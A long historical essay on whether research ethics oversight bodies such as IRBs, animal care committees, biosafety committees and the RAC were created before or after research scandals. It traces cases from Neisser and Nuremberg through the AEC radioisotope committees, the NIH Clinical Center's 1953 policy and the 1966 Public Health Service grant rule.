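# Are research ethics oversight bodies ever set up before a scandal?

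## The question, the four kinds of body and what counts as coming first

Research ethics oversight bodies are standing groups with authority to examine scientific research and to approve, change, stop or report on it. A large American research university usually has at least three: one for experiments on people, one for experiments on animals and one for work with genetically modified organisms. Their main tool is prior review, in which people other than the experimenter examine an experiment before it begins. The common account is that scandal produced these bodies. Reporters expose an abuse, the public reacts, and legislators or funders create a committee in response. If that account holds everywhere, no field gets oversight until its researchers have done wrong and the public has found out.

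Scholars disagree about whether research ethics oversight follows scandal. Hedgecoe (2016), in *Scandals, Ethics and regulatory change in biomedical research*, studied archives on Britain's research ethics committees and concluded that scandals had played a minimal role in shaping them. Part of the disagreement is about history, but much of it is about definitions. Some writers date a committee from its first meeting, others from the law that made it compulsory. They also disagree about whether a body counts as early if nothing had yet gone wrong in its own field but its founders had just seen a scandal in a related one.

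### The four bodies

The institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. Its British counterpart is the research ethics committee (REC). US federal rules require an IRB to have at least five members, including one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no other tie to the institution (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The members examine the proposed study and the information that researchers plan to give subjects when asking for their consent. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, normally by majority vote at a meeting that a nonscientist must attend. After a study starts, the board generally reviews it again at least once a year if it needs the full board's attention. If the board suspends or ends its approval, the institution must report this to the government.

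The institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews experiments on animals. The Code of Federal Regulations' section on the *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* sets a minimum of three members, including a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. Institutions that take money from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must also follow NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), which raises the minimum to five and adds a practising animal researcher and a nonscientist. Members have access to written descriptions of every proposed use of animals, and any member can call for review by the full committee. If nobody does, one designated member can approve the work alone. The committee also inspects the animal facilities every six months and investigates complaints.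 It can withhold approval and suspend work that departs from the approved plan. The institution's senior officials may block a project the committee has approved, but they may not approve one without it. The federal rules give the committee no general power to prescribe research methods or set standards for the design of experiments.

The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together in the laboratory, often from different species. NIH (2024) calls for at least five members who together can judge the safety of such work. Two must be outsiders who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, while the other two committees need only one outsider each. The lead scientist submits a protocol with a proposed level of containment, the combination of equipment, building design and working practice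 that keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The committee then independently assesses the containment, facilities and staff training. Many experiments cannot begin until it approves them. For some lower-risk work, the scientist only has to notify the committee when starting. Some work is exempt, and a few of the most hazardous experiments also need NIH's approval.

NIH is replacing these biosafety rules. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend the committees' oversight from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general, including unmodified human pathogens and toxins, but would remove genetically modified plants. It would also let a single member approve certain classes of experiment on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid, and require institutions to post their incident reports online. Public comment closed on October 19, 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety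 and Biosecurity Policy* page, and a timetable from NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for that fall.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was a single national body. NIH founded it on October 7, 1974, to draft the safety guidelines that the local biosafety committees apply, which were first published in 1976. NIH's *Charter, Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2011) provided for up to 21 voting members. A majority had to be scientists, and at least four had to know fields such as ethics, law or public health. According to the National Library of Medicine, when the US health secretary ordered the addition of several nonscientists, the biochemist Paul Berg and other researchers protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the science.

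The RAC advised the NIH Director and could not bind anyone by itself. It came to concentrate on gene therapy trials. In the mid-1990s its task shifted from approving trial protocols to offering advice on them, according to a news item on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, and it picked about a fifth of the protocols for discussion at its public meetings. From then on its main power was to make researchers answer questions in public. In 2019 a purely advisory successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), took over. A later item from the Center for Genetics and Society reported that NIH had told NExTRAC's members it was winding the committee up, although NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page still carries a charter filed on September 24, 2025.

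### Scandal, private alarm and trigger

A scandal is the public exposure of harm or wrongdoing in research that draws condemnation from outside the profession. Criticism among doctors in a medical journal becomes a scandal only when outsiders join in. An experiment that frightens people but has hurt nobody and broken no rule causes a controversy, not a scandal. Hedgecoe uses the word more narrowly, for high-profile events that indicate a failure in the regulatory system. His usage suits the study of existing committees but is less useful for the first committee in a field, because there is not yet a regulatory system that could fail.

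Private alarm is harm, wrongdoing or legal risk that people inside an institution know about and the public does not. For example, a hospital might set up a review committee because its lawyers fear a lawsuit over an experiment that went badly. The hospital would look far-sighted to outsiders. Only internal papers could show otherwise, and hospitals have little reason to publish them. The public record therefore probably overstates how many bodies were set up before any trouble.

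A trigger is the event or pressure that moved decision-makers to act, as shown by documents of the time. It may not be the most famous event of the period. In 1972 the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. Federal legislation on human research followed within two years. But Senator Edward Kennedy was already holding hearings on medical abuses when the story broke, and The Hastings Center gives him most of the credit for the reforms. The Tuskegee story may have caused the legislation or only hastened it, and we cannot tell which from the order of events alone.

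Official accounts of a trigger can also conflict. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* page attributes the committee's founding to "public concerns" about the safety of manipulating genetic material, while the National Library of Medicine attributes it to the concerns of prominent molecular biologists. The difference matters because a committee that scientists ask for is a different precedent from one that officials create to calm the public.

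### Three readings of "proactive"

In the basic sense, a body is proactive if its founders set it up before any scandal in the same field. This definition is fairly easy to apply, since scandals lead to newspaper stories and hearings. It is also generous, because a body can count as proactive even if its founders were reacting to private alarm or to a disaster in another branch of science.

On a second reading, a body comes first if it was set up before any known harm from the particular technique it oversees. This test is harder to pass in one way, because private alarm about injuries now counts against the body, and easier in another, because a technique is narrower than a field. A committee for a new kind of operation could therefore count as proactive if it started work before the operation had injured anyone, even if surgery had its first scandal long before.

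The strictest reading requires that the body was also founded before any scandal in a related field. It tests whether people can foresee trouble without having seen it in a neighbouring field. The RAC was founded two years after the Tuskegee study was exposed, so anyone who considers experiments on people related to gene splicing must call it late, whatever had happened in gene splicing itself. The reading's weakness is that "related" has no natural boundary. Defined broadly enough, it would rule out nearly every body founded since the Allies tried German doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The reading is most useful where there is evidence that the founders had the related field's scandal in mind.

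### Three dates for each body

"Set up", like "before", is ambiguous, so each kind of body needs three dates: when the first such committee met, when a funder or government agency first required one, and when a statute first did so. Different people act at each step. A few worried scientists or a cautious dean may be enough to start a first committee. Officials who control grants impose a funder's requirement. A statute has to pass a legislature, which has many other demands on its time and may act only when the public is paying attention.

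The date of a funder's requirement is especially important in the United States, where oversight depends largely on funding conditions. NIH requires a biosafety committee as a condition of its awards, and the Public Health Service will not fund animal experiments without the animal committee's approval. Such a requirement can cover most of a country's university research years before any legislature votes on the matter.

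A body can be early on one date and late on another. The US Public Health Service required committee review of the human research it funded in 1966, as Hedgecoe notes. The National Research Act, which *Regulating Human Research* describes as the origin of the commission that wrote America's basic principles of research ethics, dates from 1974. The Tuskegee story broke between the two. Someone who measures from the statute will see a reaction to Tuskegee, and someone who measures from the funder's rule will see a system that was already six years old. Neither has the facts wrong. (Whether the 1966 rule was itself a response to something is a separate question.)

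Each date can be mistaken in a different way. The first committee is the hardest to date, since a local group may leave few papers and an earlier one can always turn up. With statutes, the risk is picking the wrong one. Resnik and Hofweber's chronology of research ethics, which they present as their own selection of events, lists the Animal Welfare Act under 1966, but a law about laboratory animals does not necessarily cover committees. The Health Research Extension Act, which required animal care committees at institutions with federal health research funds, came in 1985. Some bodies may also lack one of the dates. Resnik and Hofweber trace the biosafety committees to the 1976 guidelines, and the national requirement still rests on the terms of NIH's awards, so it appears never to have had its own federal statute.

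### Theories of how oversight changes

Dates can show whether an oversight body or a scandal came first, but explaining why requires a theory of how institutions change. The dominant theory in writing on ethics review is punctuated equilibrium. In this theory, the underlying structure of institutions allows only small adjustments for long periods, until a shock breaks that structure and the institutions change abruptly. When the theory is applied to research oversight, the shock is a scandal. Regulators respond hurriedly and often disproportionately, and the new arrangement lasts until the next scandal.

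Hedgecoe draws two testable predictions from this theory:

- Changes in ethics review should, by and large, follow scandals.
- Scandals, when they happen, should lead directly to changes in ethics review.

A body founded when there was no scandal counts against the first prediction, though one exception does not refute a theory that is only meant to hold "by and large". The second prediction is easier to neglect. Anyone who starts from existing committees and looks for their causes will tend to find a scandal, because research has had many, and will miss the scandals that changed nothing. A fair test must also start from the scandals and trace what, if anything, they led to.

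The rival view is that large changes build up from small ones. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, on whom Hedgecoe relies, describe several ways this can happen. In layering, people attach new rules to old ones until the institution works differently. An advisory committee might first acquire a fixed membership, years later a duty to keep minutes, and eventually the power to refuse approval. In displacement, a new institution appears beside an old one, competes with it and may take over its work. Insiders often drive either process by bending the rules towards their own interests, and they may not be the people who designed the institution.

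Some changes combine layering and displacement. NIH's draft biosafety policy, for example, would replace the rule book but keep the committees that apply it. Layering also makes it harder to say whether oversight came before a scandal. If a committee gained its powers over twenty years, a scandal in the middle of that period came after the committee was set up but before it had all its powers. Layering explains how oversight grows better than how it begins, because it adds new rules to existing ones.

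Organisations may also set up committees by copying others under outside pressure. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used the term coercive isomorphism for cases where an organisation takes on a form because another organisation, on which it depends for money or standing, presses it to. Hedgecoe explains the beginning of Britain's committees this way, as a response to the American funder's rule of 1966. Imitation can lead to a committee in a country or field that has had no scandal of its own, and on the basic reading that committee is proactive. But its founders may have foreseen no problems and simply wanted to keep their grants. If the body they copied was itself the product of a scandal, then scandal was still an indirect cause.

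## Human experiments before compulsory review, 1900–1965

Governments wrote rules for experiments on people decades before they required committees to apply them. The best-known early rules came from Prussia in 1900, the German government in 1931 and an American military tribunal at Nuremberg in 1947. All three followed public scandals and relied on doctors to police themselves. Committees that reviewed experiments in advance appeared in the United States from 1946, in the government programme that supplied radioactive materials to hospitals and in NIH's new research hospital. Neither had had a research scandal of its own. These committees are the strongest early candidates for proactive oversight, but officials in both places also had reason to worry about lawsuits.

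### Rules without committees

In 1892 Albert Neisser, a professor of dermatology at the University of Breslau, tried to immunise seven healthy people, four children and three adolescent prostitutes, against syphilis by injecting them with serum from patients who had the disease. According to Schneider's *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History* (2005), all seven contracted syphilis, and Neisser had no consent from them or their parents or guardians. The press took up the case, and in 1900 the Prussian minister responsible for medical affairs issued instructions to the directors of clinics and other medical facilities. These prohibited interventions for purposes other than diagnosis, treatment or immunisation if the subject was a minor or not fully competent, had not clearly consented, or had consented without a proper explanation of the possible harm.

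Judging by their title, the instructions were orders from a minister to the heads of hospitals, although Schneider calls them a law. They created no body to examine experiments beforehand. The exceptions also weakened them, because Neisser had been trying to immunise people, and a doctor who repeated his work could have argued that the prohibition did not apply.

In 1930 doctors in the German city of Lübeck gave newborn babies a new tuberculosis vaccine, BCG, from a supply that contained virulent tuberculosis bacteria, and more than seventy of the babies died. It again mattered whether the procedure counted as an experiment. Albert Calmette, one of the vaccine's inventors, argued that BCG was now routine treatment, in which case the doctors had not needed to tell parents about its risks. Julius Moses, a doctor and member of parliament who condemned the profession's "experimental mania", drafted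 guidelines for human experiments, and the government adopted guidelines in 1931 after debate in parliament and the press. Because Moses was a campaigner on the subject, the Lübeck deaths may only have hastened rules that already had support, though the usual account is that the deaths caused the guidelines.

The 1931 guidelines applied throughout Germany and were more detailed than the Prussian instructions. They covered both new treatments and experiments that could not benefit the patient, and they required informed consent for both, except when treatment was urgent. But they too depended on doctors and their superiors to comply. About a decade later, German doctors were experimenting on concentration camp prisoners, and the government had no interest in stopping them.

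An American tribunal began trying 23 German doctors and administrators in December 1946. It heard evidence that doctors had shot prisoners to study blood clotting and exposed others to low air pressure to see how long they would live. Several defendants replied that their work differed little from earlier German and American experiments. Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander, two American doctors who assisted the prosecution, wrote a memorandum on legitimate research. The judges based a section of their 1947 verdict on it, and the ten points in that section are the Nuremberg Code. Under the code, the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The code also calls for prior animal experiments and for risks no greater than the importance of the problem justifies, and it allows the subject to stop the experiment at any point.

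The code gave each person who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment a duty to check consent, which they could not safely delegate. Schneider considers this a very naive approach to enforcement. This rule is also nearly the opposite of committee review, which takes part of the judgement away from the experimenter. The code did not have the force of law in the United States. Some people there thought it applied only to healthy subjects and not to research on patients, according to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Framework for Protecting Humans in Research*.

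American institutions did respond to the trial in other ways. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) reports that the American Medical Association adopted its first code of research ethics in 1946, while the trial was under way, because it anticipated concern about research abuses. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson issued rules, known as the *Wilson Memorandum*, for experiments related to atomic, biological and chemical warfare. They barred the use of prisoners of war and required the secretary of the relevant armed service to approve each study, a form of prior review by an official instead of a committee. But the memorandum was classified top secret until 1975, so many of the researchers who might have followed it could not have read it.

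### Review of radioisotopes from 1946

Doctors use small amounts of radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of chemical elements, as tracers to follow a substance through the body, and larger amounts to irradiate diseased tissue. Researchers had limited supplies until the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, offered them isotopes from its facilities. On January 3, 1946, scientists at the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent the project's medical director, Stafford Warren, a complete proposal for national distribution. The project's leader then asked the National Academy of Sciences to nominate an advisory committee, according to an index of the project's papers, *Information on Policy and Operations in Connection with the National Distribution*. The journal *Science* published the announcement of the scheme in June. A new civilian agency, the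 Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the scheme on January 1, 1947, and changed little about it.

Most of what is known about the scheme comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US government panel that investigated Cold War radiation research and reported in 1995. A researcher who wanted to use isotopes in people needed approval first from a radioisotope committee at their own institution and then from the AEC's Subcommittee on Human Applications, a small group of experts who did most of their reviews by mail and met formally once a year. The AEC supplied the isotopes, so it could enforce a refusal by not shipping them.

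The local committees began as a way to manage scarce isotopes, not to safeguard patients. The government wanted each institution to settle its own priorities before it applied for them, as ACHRE's *Local Oversight* explains. Supply soon increased, and the committees turned to physical safety. Massachusetts General Hospital formed its committee in May 1946, before the requirement, but the other institutions whose records ACHRE examined formed theirs when the AEC told them to.

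The subcommittee started by judging each case separately and gradually developed categories, which ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution* describes:

- For tracer studies in healthy adults with short-lived isotopes, applicants had to supply evidence of where the isotope went in the body and how long it stayed there.
- For isotopes that remained in the body longer than twenty days, the subcommittee applied the dose limits for people who worked with radiation, though it could permit more in special cases.
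- It discouraged studies in healthy children, but would consider important ones if no other method would work and the dose seemed harmless.
- It allowed larger doses in some very ill patients if three physicians took responsibility, the patient consented and obvious injury was unlikely.

One case shows how the subcommittee worked. A researcher asked for phosphorus-32 to measure blood volume in children, at doses of up to one microcurie per kilogram of body weight. Three of the four members approved, and the AEC allocated the material before the fourth had replied. The fourth member's late reply led the subcommittee to reconsider, and three of the four now wanted to reject the application and require the researcher to explain why the study needed children and to keep the dose below half a microcurie per kilogram. The members evidently took the work seriously, but they had no settled standard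 of safety, and the AEC could allocate material before all of them had replied.

The AEC was also willing to punish researchers who bypassed the subcommittee. When a company called Tracerlab used iodine-131 in a human study without proper review, the AEC threatened to end all its isotope shipments if it did so again, even though the study had hurt nobody. Losing the shipments would have put the company out of business. Its president told employees that anyone who repeated the violation would be dismissed automatically.

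Local committees could also change the design of a study. In 1955 the University of Michigan's committee considered a plan to expose healthy volunteers to more than the maximum permissible dose. It could not decide whether this was justifiable, and suggested more sensitive counting equipment that might allow a lower dose. In 1953 the University of Chicago's committee approved a study of hormone metabolism in women, but restricted the first round to women who were sterile or planned to be sterilised after an abortion, and made any expansion depend on the results.

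The isotope committees qualify as oversight bodies, but they took a narrow view of ethics. They examined dose and safety in detail but generally had no procedure for checking consent. In 1953 the standard application form at Massachusetts General Hospital had no place to describe how the researcher would obtain consent. When the Veterans Administration asked in 1948 whether patients should sign release slips, Shields Warren, who directed the AEC's medical division, advised against it. He regarded isotopes as part of normal medical practice and thought the slips would draw "undue and unwholesome attention" to them. Calmette had reasoned in much the same way about BCG.

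At the Walter E. Fernald State School in Massachusetts, researchers gave pupils radioactive calcium to study their metabolism. Prior review by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) limited the dose for most of the children, but it did not ensure that their parents knew what the experiment was. The AEC allowed the researchers to give a dying ten-year-old fifty times the amount it permitted for other subjects, under the policy for very ill patients, which required consent. The letter to parents did not mention radioactive tracers, and the researchers treated a failure to reply as approval.

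The committees later began to fill this gap. In 1956 the Michigan committee recommended a signed release for healthy volunteers, and the AEC's guide of the same year limited experiments on healthy subjects to volunteers who had heard an explanation of the study and the effects of radiation. By 1967 the Michigan committee wanted subjects to explain the experiment back to the researcher. ACHRE concluded that the AEC had, "probably unwittingly", created a structure that could later take on informed consent. A committee founded to share out scarce material acquired responsibility for safety and then for consent, which is a clear example of layering.

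### Plutonium injections and the fear of lawsuits

The isotope scheme would not count as proactive if officials set up its committees because they were privately alarmed by secret plutonium experiments. During and after the war, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. The Department of Energy's *Righting Past Wrongs* puts the number of patients at 18. The injections offered them no expected medical benefit, and the experiments drew wide public attention only after a newspaper investigation in 1993.

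Some of the people involved in the scheme did know about the plutonium injections. Joseph Hamilton, who had joined the Subcommittee on Human Applications by 1948, had reported on one of them. Andrew Dowdy, an earlier member, worked at Rochester, where doctors had carried out part of the experiment. In 1947 he tried to protect a colleague there from "possible legal entanglements". The subcommittee therefore drew some of its members from the group that had conducted or handled the plutonium research.

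However, knowing about the injections did not necessarily mean being alarmed by them, and the dates fit poorly with the idea that alarm prompted the isotope scheme. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the injections, so he apparently saw no great danger in publicity. The reaction came after the civilian AEC took over. On February 28, 1947, one of its declassification officers warned that unless the legal documents were in order, the experiments exposed the government to a "devastating lawsuit", according to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*. By then, the isotope scheme had been public for eight months, and more than a year had passed since it was proposed in January 1946.

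Once alarmed, the AEC responded with secrecy and conditions for future experiments rather than committee review. It kept the plutonium reports secret, more because of public relations and legal liability than national security. In letters written in 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required researchers to have a reasonable hope that the substance would help the patient. In April he required at least two doctors to certify that the patient understood and agreed, and in November he called for the patient's informed consent in writing. The AEC does not seem to have sent these rules to people who applied for isotopes. If fear of lawsuits had shaped the isotope scheme, we would expect the AEC to have insisted on signed consent, but Shields Warren gave the Veterans Administration the opposite advice.

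On the present evidence, the isotope committees came before the documented alarm, although someone in the Manhattan Project may have been uneasy in 1945 and left no record of it. The committees therefore count as proactive in the basic sense if medical isotopes are treated as their own field. Whether they pass the stricter tests is less clear, because their founders already had a well-publicized example of what radioactive material could do to the body: radium had poisoned American watch-dial painters in the 1920s.

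The programme's founders also had a reason to want it to go smoothly. Most of the AEC's work was on secret weapons, and ACHRE calls the agency's biomedical research its "proud public face". The AEC's director of research said in 1950 that the goal was to make isotopes as much like ordinary commercial goods as possible. The founders foresaw shortages and radiation injuries, but there is little sign that they foresaw an ethical problem.

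### Group consideration at the NIH Clinical Center

NIH opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, in Bethesda, Maryland, in July 1953. It had room for about 500 patients, but only 115 beds were occupied by the following January. On November 17, 1953, four months after the first admission, the NIH Director approved a policy on "group consideration" of risky or unusual research. The text appears with NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953).

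The policy gave principal investigators primary responsibility for planning and conducting their studies. They had to take a project to a central group only if it involved a procedure that was unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous. The policy recognised two kinds of hazard: danger to the subject's life or health, and danger to a patient's chances of cure if researchers withheld or delayed an established treatment. Investigators could not avoid review just by citing others' published reports of the same procedure without known ill effects.

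A project that met the test went through these steps:

1. The investigator described the procedure and explained why it was necessary, citing the literature, animal work, other research on people and, as far as possible, the potential hazard.
2. A committee "or other mechanism" in the investigator's own institute examined the rationale, the medical and ethical questions, and the staff and facilities available to reduce the danger. It could recommend approval, with or without changes, or disapproval, or send the case to the hospital's Medical Board. NIH expected most cases to end here.
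3. Difficult cases went to the Medical Board's Clinical Research Committee, which could call on outside experts. The directors of NIH, the hospital and the institutes could refer cases to it. An investigator could ask the institute's director to seek the Board's advice.
4. The committee sent its recommendation through the Board to the institute and the NIH Director.

The policy also provided for a small committee covering the whole Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, to draft principles and handle problems of wider importance.

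All these groups were advisory, and officials made the decisions. The Medical Board consisted of a representative from each institute, the hospital's director, its chief of professional services, and six other members from lists drawn up by the institute representatives and the hospital's director. The NIH Director appointed all the members. The rules did not require a nonscientist or anyone from outside NIH. An investigator's colleagues therefore reviewed the plans, though these reviewers would usually have no part in the study.

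The physician in charge remained responsible for informing the patient and obtaining agreement. The policy described the patient as a member of the research team, entitled to an understandable explanation of the study and especially of its dangers. If the procedure departed from accepted practice, the patient also had to agree voluntarily, and the physician recorded the explanation and agreement on the chart. The patient had to sign a statement only if the physician or a review group thought the procedure was unusually hazardous.

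Healthy volunteers received more protection than patients. Frankel (1972), who interviewed many of the officials, reports in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* that all research on healthy volunteers went to the Clinical Research Committee, while studies of patients went there only on referral. The 1953 text does not contain this rule. According to the National Academies, NIH extended review and written consent to all its own research on healthy volunteers in 1954, so Frankel was probably describing the policy after that change.

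James Shannon, a former NIH Director, told Frankel that the reason for the difference was the doctor-patient relationship, in which officials had decided it would be "intrusive" for an administrative body to interfere. Healthy volunteers had no such relationship with the researchers. Many were Mennonites or members of other religious groups who regarded the work as a form of service. *An abnormal reunion*, in The Scientist, recounts that some of them spent weeks on experimental diets such as coconut oil and skim milk. According to NIH's *Beacon of Hope*, the hospital also tested prisoners until Jack Masur, who became its director for a second time in 1956, ended the practice.

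As a result, a sick person who depended on the researcher for treatment might get less independent review than a healthy person who could go home. This distinction was common at the time. The isotope programme's 1956 guide also stated a consent requirement for healthy subjects but not for terminal patients.

### Why NIH chose committees

Drawing on extensive archival research, the sociologist and historian Laura Stark argues in *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) that NIH adopted group consideration because it solved several practical problems for an institution that wanted to do research on people. Her explanation differs from the natural assumption that NIH was responding to Nuremberg. The hospital opened six years after the verdict, and the National Academies say that public policy on human research began to form in the late 1940s largely because of the Nazi experiments.

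One of them was NIH's internal organisation. The institutes shared a hospital but did very different work, and a committee procedure could accommodate them without a common set of ethical rules. It also preserved researchers' traditional discretion. NIH's own history supports this part of the argument. At a series of meetings in December 1949, the institute directors gave their institutes responsibility for patients from admission to discharge and left the central hospital with comparatively little authority. *Beacon of Hope* describes scientific freedom as the hospital's hallmark even before it opened. The institutes' authority and this commitment to scientific freedom would have made it hard to impose detailed central rules.

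Stark also argues that NIH designed group review so that researchers could avoid consent documents. The policy partly supports this claim. When a procedure merely departed from accepted practice, the committee considered the plan and the doctor wrote a note, but the patient signed nothing. However, the policy required signed consent for unusually hazardous procedures, so NIH limited its use rather than ending it. Stark reports that NIH researchers continued to oppose documents from patients into the 1960s, even after a new federal drug law had brought NIH under the Food and Drug Administration's regulations.

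The third motive was legal protection. Stark argues that NIH led in protecting human subjects partly to deflect lawsuits from Bethesda to other research sites. That argument applies most directly to the later spread of committees, but the legal danger already existed in 1953. No federal or state statutes covered human experiments before 1950, and the relevant court cases mostly concerned malpractice. Judges tended to treat departures from accepted practice as a sign of negligence. In *Carpenter v. Blake*, a New York case of 1871, the court held that doctors should not depart from a treatment that others had long followed. But in *Fortner v. Koch* in 1935, a Michigan court accepted that medicine needed some experiments, provided that the patient knew and consented and that the doctor did not stray too far from accepted methods.

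This was awkward for the Clinical Center, because its purpose was to depart from accepted methods. Edward Rourke, formerly a lawyer in NIH's parent department, told Frankel that if the hospital meant anything, it was "doing nonstandard things" to acquire new information. The title of the 1953 policy refers to procedures "deviating from accepted medical practice", wording very close to that of the malpractice cases. Lawyers and researchers at a 1959 conference observed that courts would look to the methods of reputable institutions when deciding whether researchers had acted properly. A record of approval by senior colleagues could therefore help defend a doctor who had no established practice to cite.

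The policy's contents also match the Nuremberg Code poorly. NIH's requirements varied with the procedure, whereas the code requires consent from every subject. NIH also involved a group in the judgement that the code leaves to the experimenter. Under the code, a potentially deadly experiment might be permissible if the physicians also serve as subjects, but NIH prohibited self-experimentation without the Director's written permission. Frankel's interviewees remembered asking how much risk was appropriate and what people should know beforehand. None of the remarks he quotes about the 1953 policy mentions Nuremberg, though this is weaker evidence because the interviewees were speaking eighteen years later.

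Stark's seems to us the better explanation of why NIH adopted committees in particular. Nuremberg probably made some policy on human subjects more likely, and it may account for the language about voluntary agreement, but it does not explain why the policy required review by colleagues.

Whether the 1953 policy counts as proactive depends on how broadly the field is defined. If it includes all human experiments, the Neisser and Nuremberg scandals had already happened, so no committee for human research could have come first. If it includes only American medical research, NIH was about a decade early. The sources describe no injury or lawsuit at the Clinical Center that prompted the policy. NIH seems to have been anticipating legal trouble, which still counts as foresight, though it was meant to protect the institution at least as much as its patients.

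### Few imitators before 1966

The two schemes spread in different ways, and neither became a general system. The isotope committees reached many institutions because any that wanted the isotopes had to have one. Eight Veterans Administration hospitals had set up radioisotope units by the end of 1948, and the AEC asked each for a committee. Over the following decades such committees reviewed thousands of applications, but they oversaw only work with radiation. Michigan's committee had a broad remit for the time, covering all radioactive substances on campus and not just those from the AEC. A researcher there who wanted to test a new drug or operation still had no reason to consult it.

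NIH's policy had the opposite limitation, covering many kinds of medical research but only research that NIH did itself. Most of the universities and hospitals that received its grants had no equivalent obligation. Panels of scientists judged the scientific merit of grant applications, and advisory councils then considered their importance to the institute's mission. Frankel found that neither group had to apply any particular ethical principles, and that both relied on their members' experience and professional codes. Once NIH had approved a project, the investigator and the institution could be responsible for it for up to seven years.

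Until the Public Health Service made committee review a condition of its grants in 1966, a university researcher with NIH money could carry out a hazardous experiment that would have needed a committee's review first at NIH's own hospital in Bethesda. This left a great deal of research without required review. Frankel reports that by 1970 NIH was awarding more than 11,000 grants a year and that slightly over 30 percent involved human subjects. The National Academies attribute the delay in requiring review partly to policymakers' reluctance to intrude on the doctor-patient relationship, which was also why NIH had been less strict about studies of patients in its own hospital.

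## How review of human research became law in the United States, 1963–1991

Committee review of experiments on people became a general requirement in the United States in two steps. In February 1966 the Surgeon General made it a condition of the Public Health Service's research grants, and in July 1974 Congress made it law. The Tuskegee syphilis study became a scandal only in 1972, so it can't have prompted the first step, although many accounts trace the whole system to famous scandals. *Institutional review boards* (2011), for example, names the Nuremberg trial and the Tuskegee study as the events that did most to show the need for such boards. A smaller scandal at a Brooklyn hospital probably hastened the 1966 policy, but NIH officials were already worried about the research they funded. The Tuskegee scandal later led Congress to require a kind of committee that hundreds of institutions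 already had.

### Cancer cells at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital

In the summer of 1963, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly and debilitated patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. Chester Southam, who studied cancer at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, ran the experiment with Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine. They told the patients to expect something experimental but did not mention cancer cells or ask for written consent. Grants from the Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society paid for the research.

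By February 1964 the journal *Science* was reporting a public debate about the case. New York State's regents, who could discipline doctors, later found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and of unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation for a year. The case counts as a scandal because the public knew about it and people outside the profession condemned it. Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, observe that abuses in medical experiments have caused major scandals even when little physical harm could be proved. They attribute this to the memory of the Nazi experiments and to a fear that science had escaped social control.

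In a related lawsuit, *Fink v. Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital*, the hospital demanded that the Public Health Service, as a sponsor of the research, take over its defence. The service refused and denied any legal responsibility. The parties settled out of court, reportedly for a large sum, so no judge ruled on whether a government agency was liable for experiments it had funded.

### What prompted the policy of February 1966

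In the late 1950s, NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, or something like it, for the outside research it funded. It gave up largely because officials could not devise a single code to suit the whole range of biomedical experiments. In January 1960, it gave Boston University's Law-Medicine Research Institute a three-year grant to study what researchers did in practice. The institute surveyed 86 departments of medicine in 1962. Of the 52 that replied, only nine had a document setting out procedures for clinical research, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general.

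James Shannon, NIH's director, was also thinking about a surgeon at a university hospital who had transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the medical school. The transplant failed, and Shannon believed that, given what was known at the time, it had been unlikely to help the patient or produce new information.

Most of what is known about the next steps comes from Frankel, who read the officials' memos as well as interviewing them. He published his account in February 1972, before the Tuskegee story broke, so hindsight about Tuskegee cannot have coloured it. The sequence was as follows:

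| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1963 | Southam and Mandel carry out the Brooklyn experiment |
| Late 1963 | NIH and the Surgeon General's office begin detailed discussions of human research |
| February 7, 1964 | *Science* reports on the cancer-cell injections |
| February 20, 1964 | Robert Livingston, an NIH official, sends Shannon a plan for a study of the ethics of clinical research |
| November 4, 1964 | Livingston submits his report |
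| March 15, 1965 | The National Heart Institute, part of NIH, adopts a procedure for asking institutions to accept responsibility for hazardous research; an NIH-wide committee endorses its principles in July |
| September 28, 1965 | Shannon puts a draft resolution on peer review to the National Advisory Health Council |
| December 3, 1965 | The council adopts a resolution calling for prior review |
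| February 8, 1966 | Surgeon General William Stewart makes prior review a condition of research grants |
| June 16, 1966 | Henry Beecher publishes "Ethics and Clinical Research" |
| July 1, 1966 | Stewart issues a revised policy |

Beecher was a Harvard anaesthetist, and his article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 experiments with serious ethical problems. He wrote that many of the patients had never had the risk properly explained. Edgar and Rothman call the article the most important of the exposures that led NIH to act. The article cannot have prompted the February policy, which came four months earlier. Beecher's opinions may still have had some influence, because he had published a book on human experiments in 1959 and had lectured on the examples before he wrote them up.

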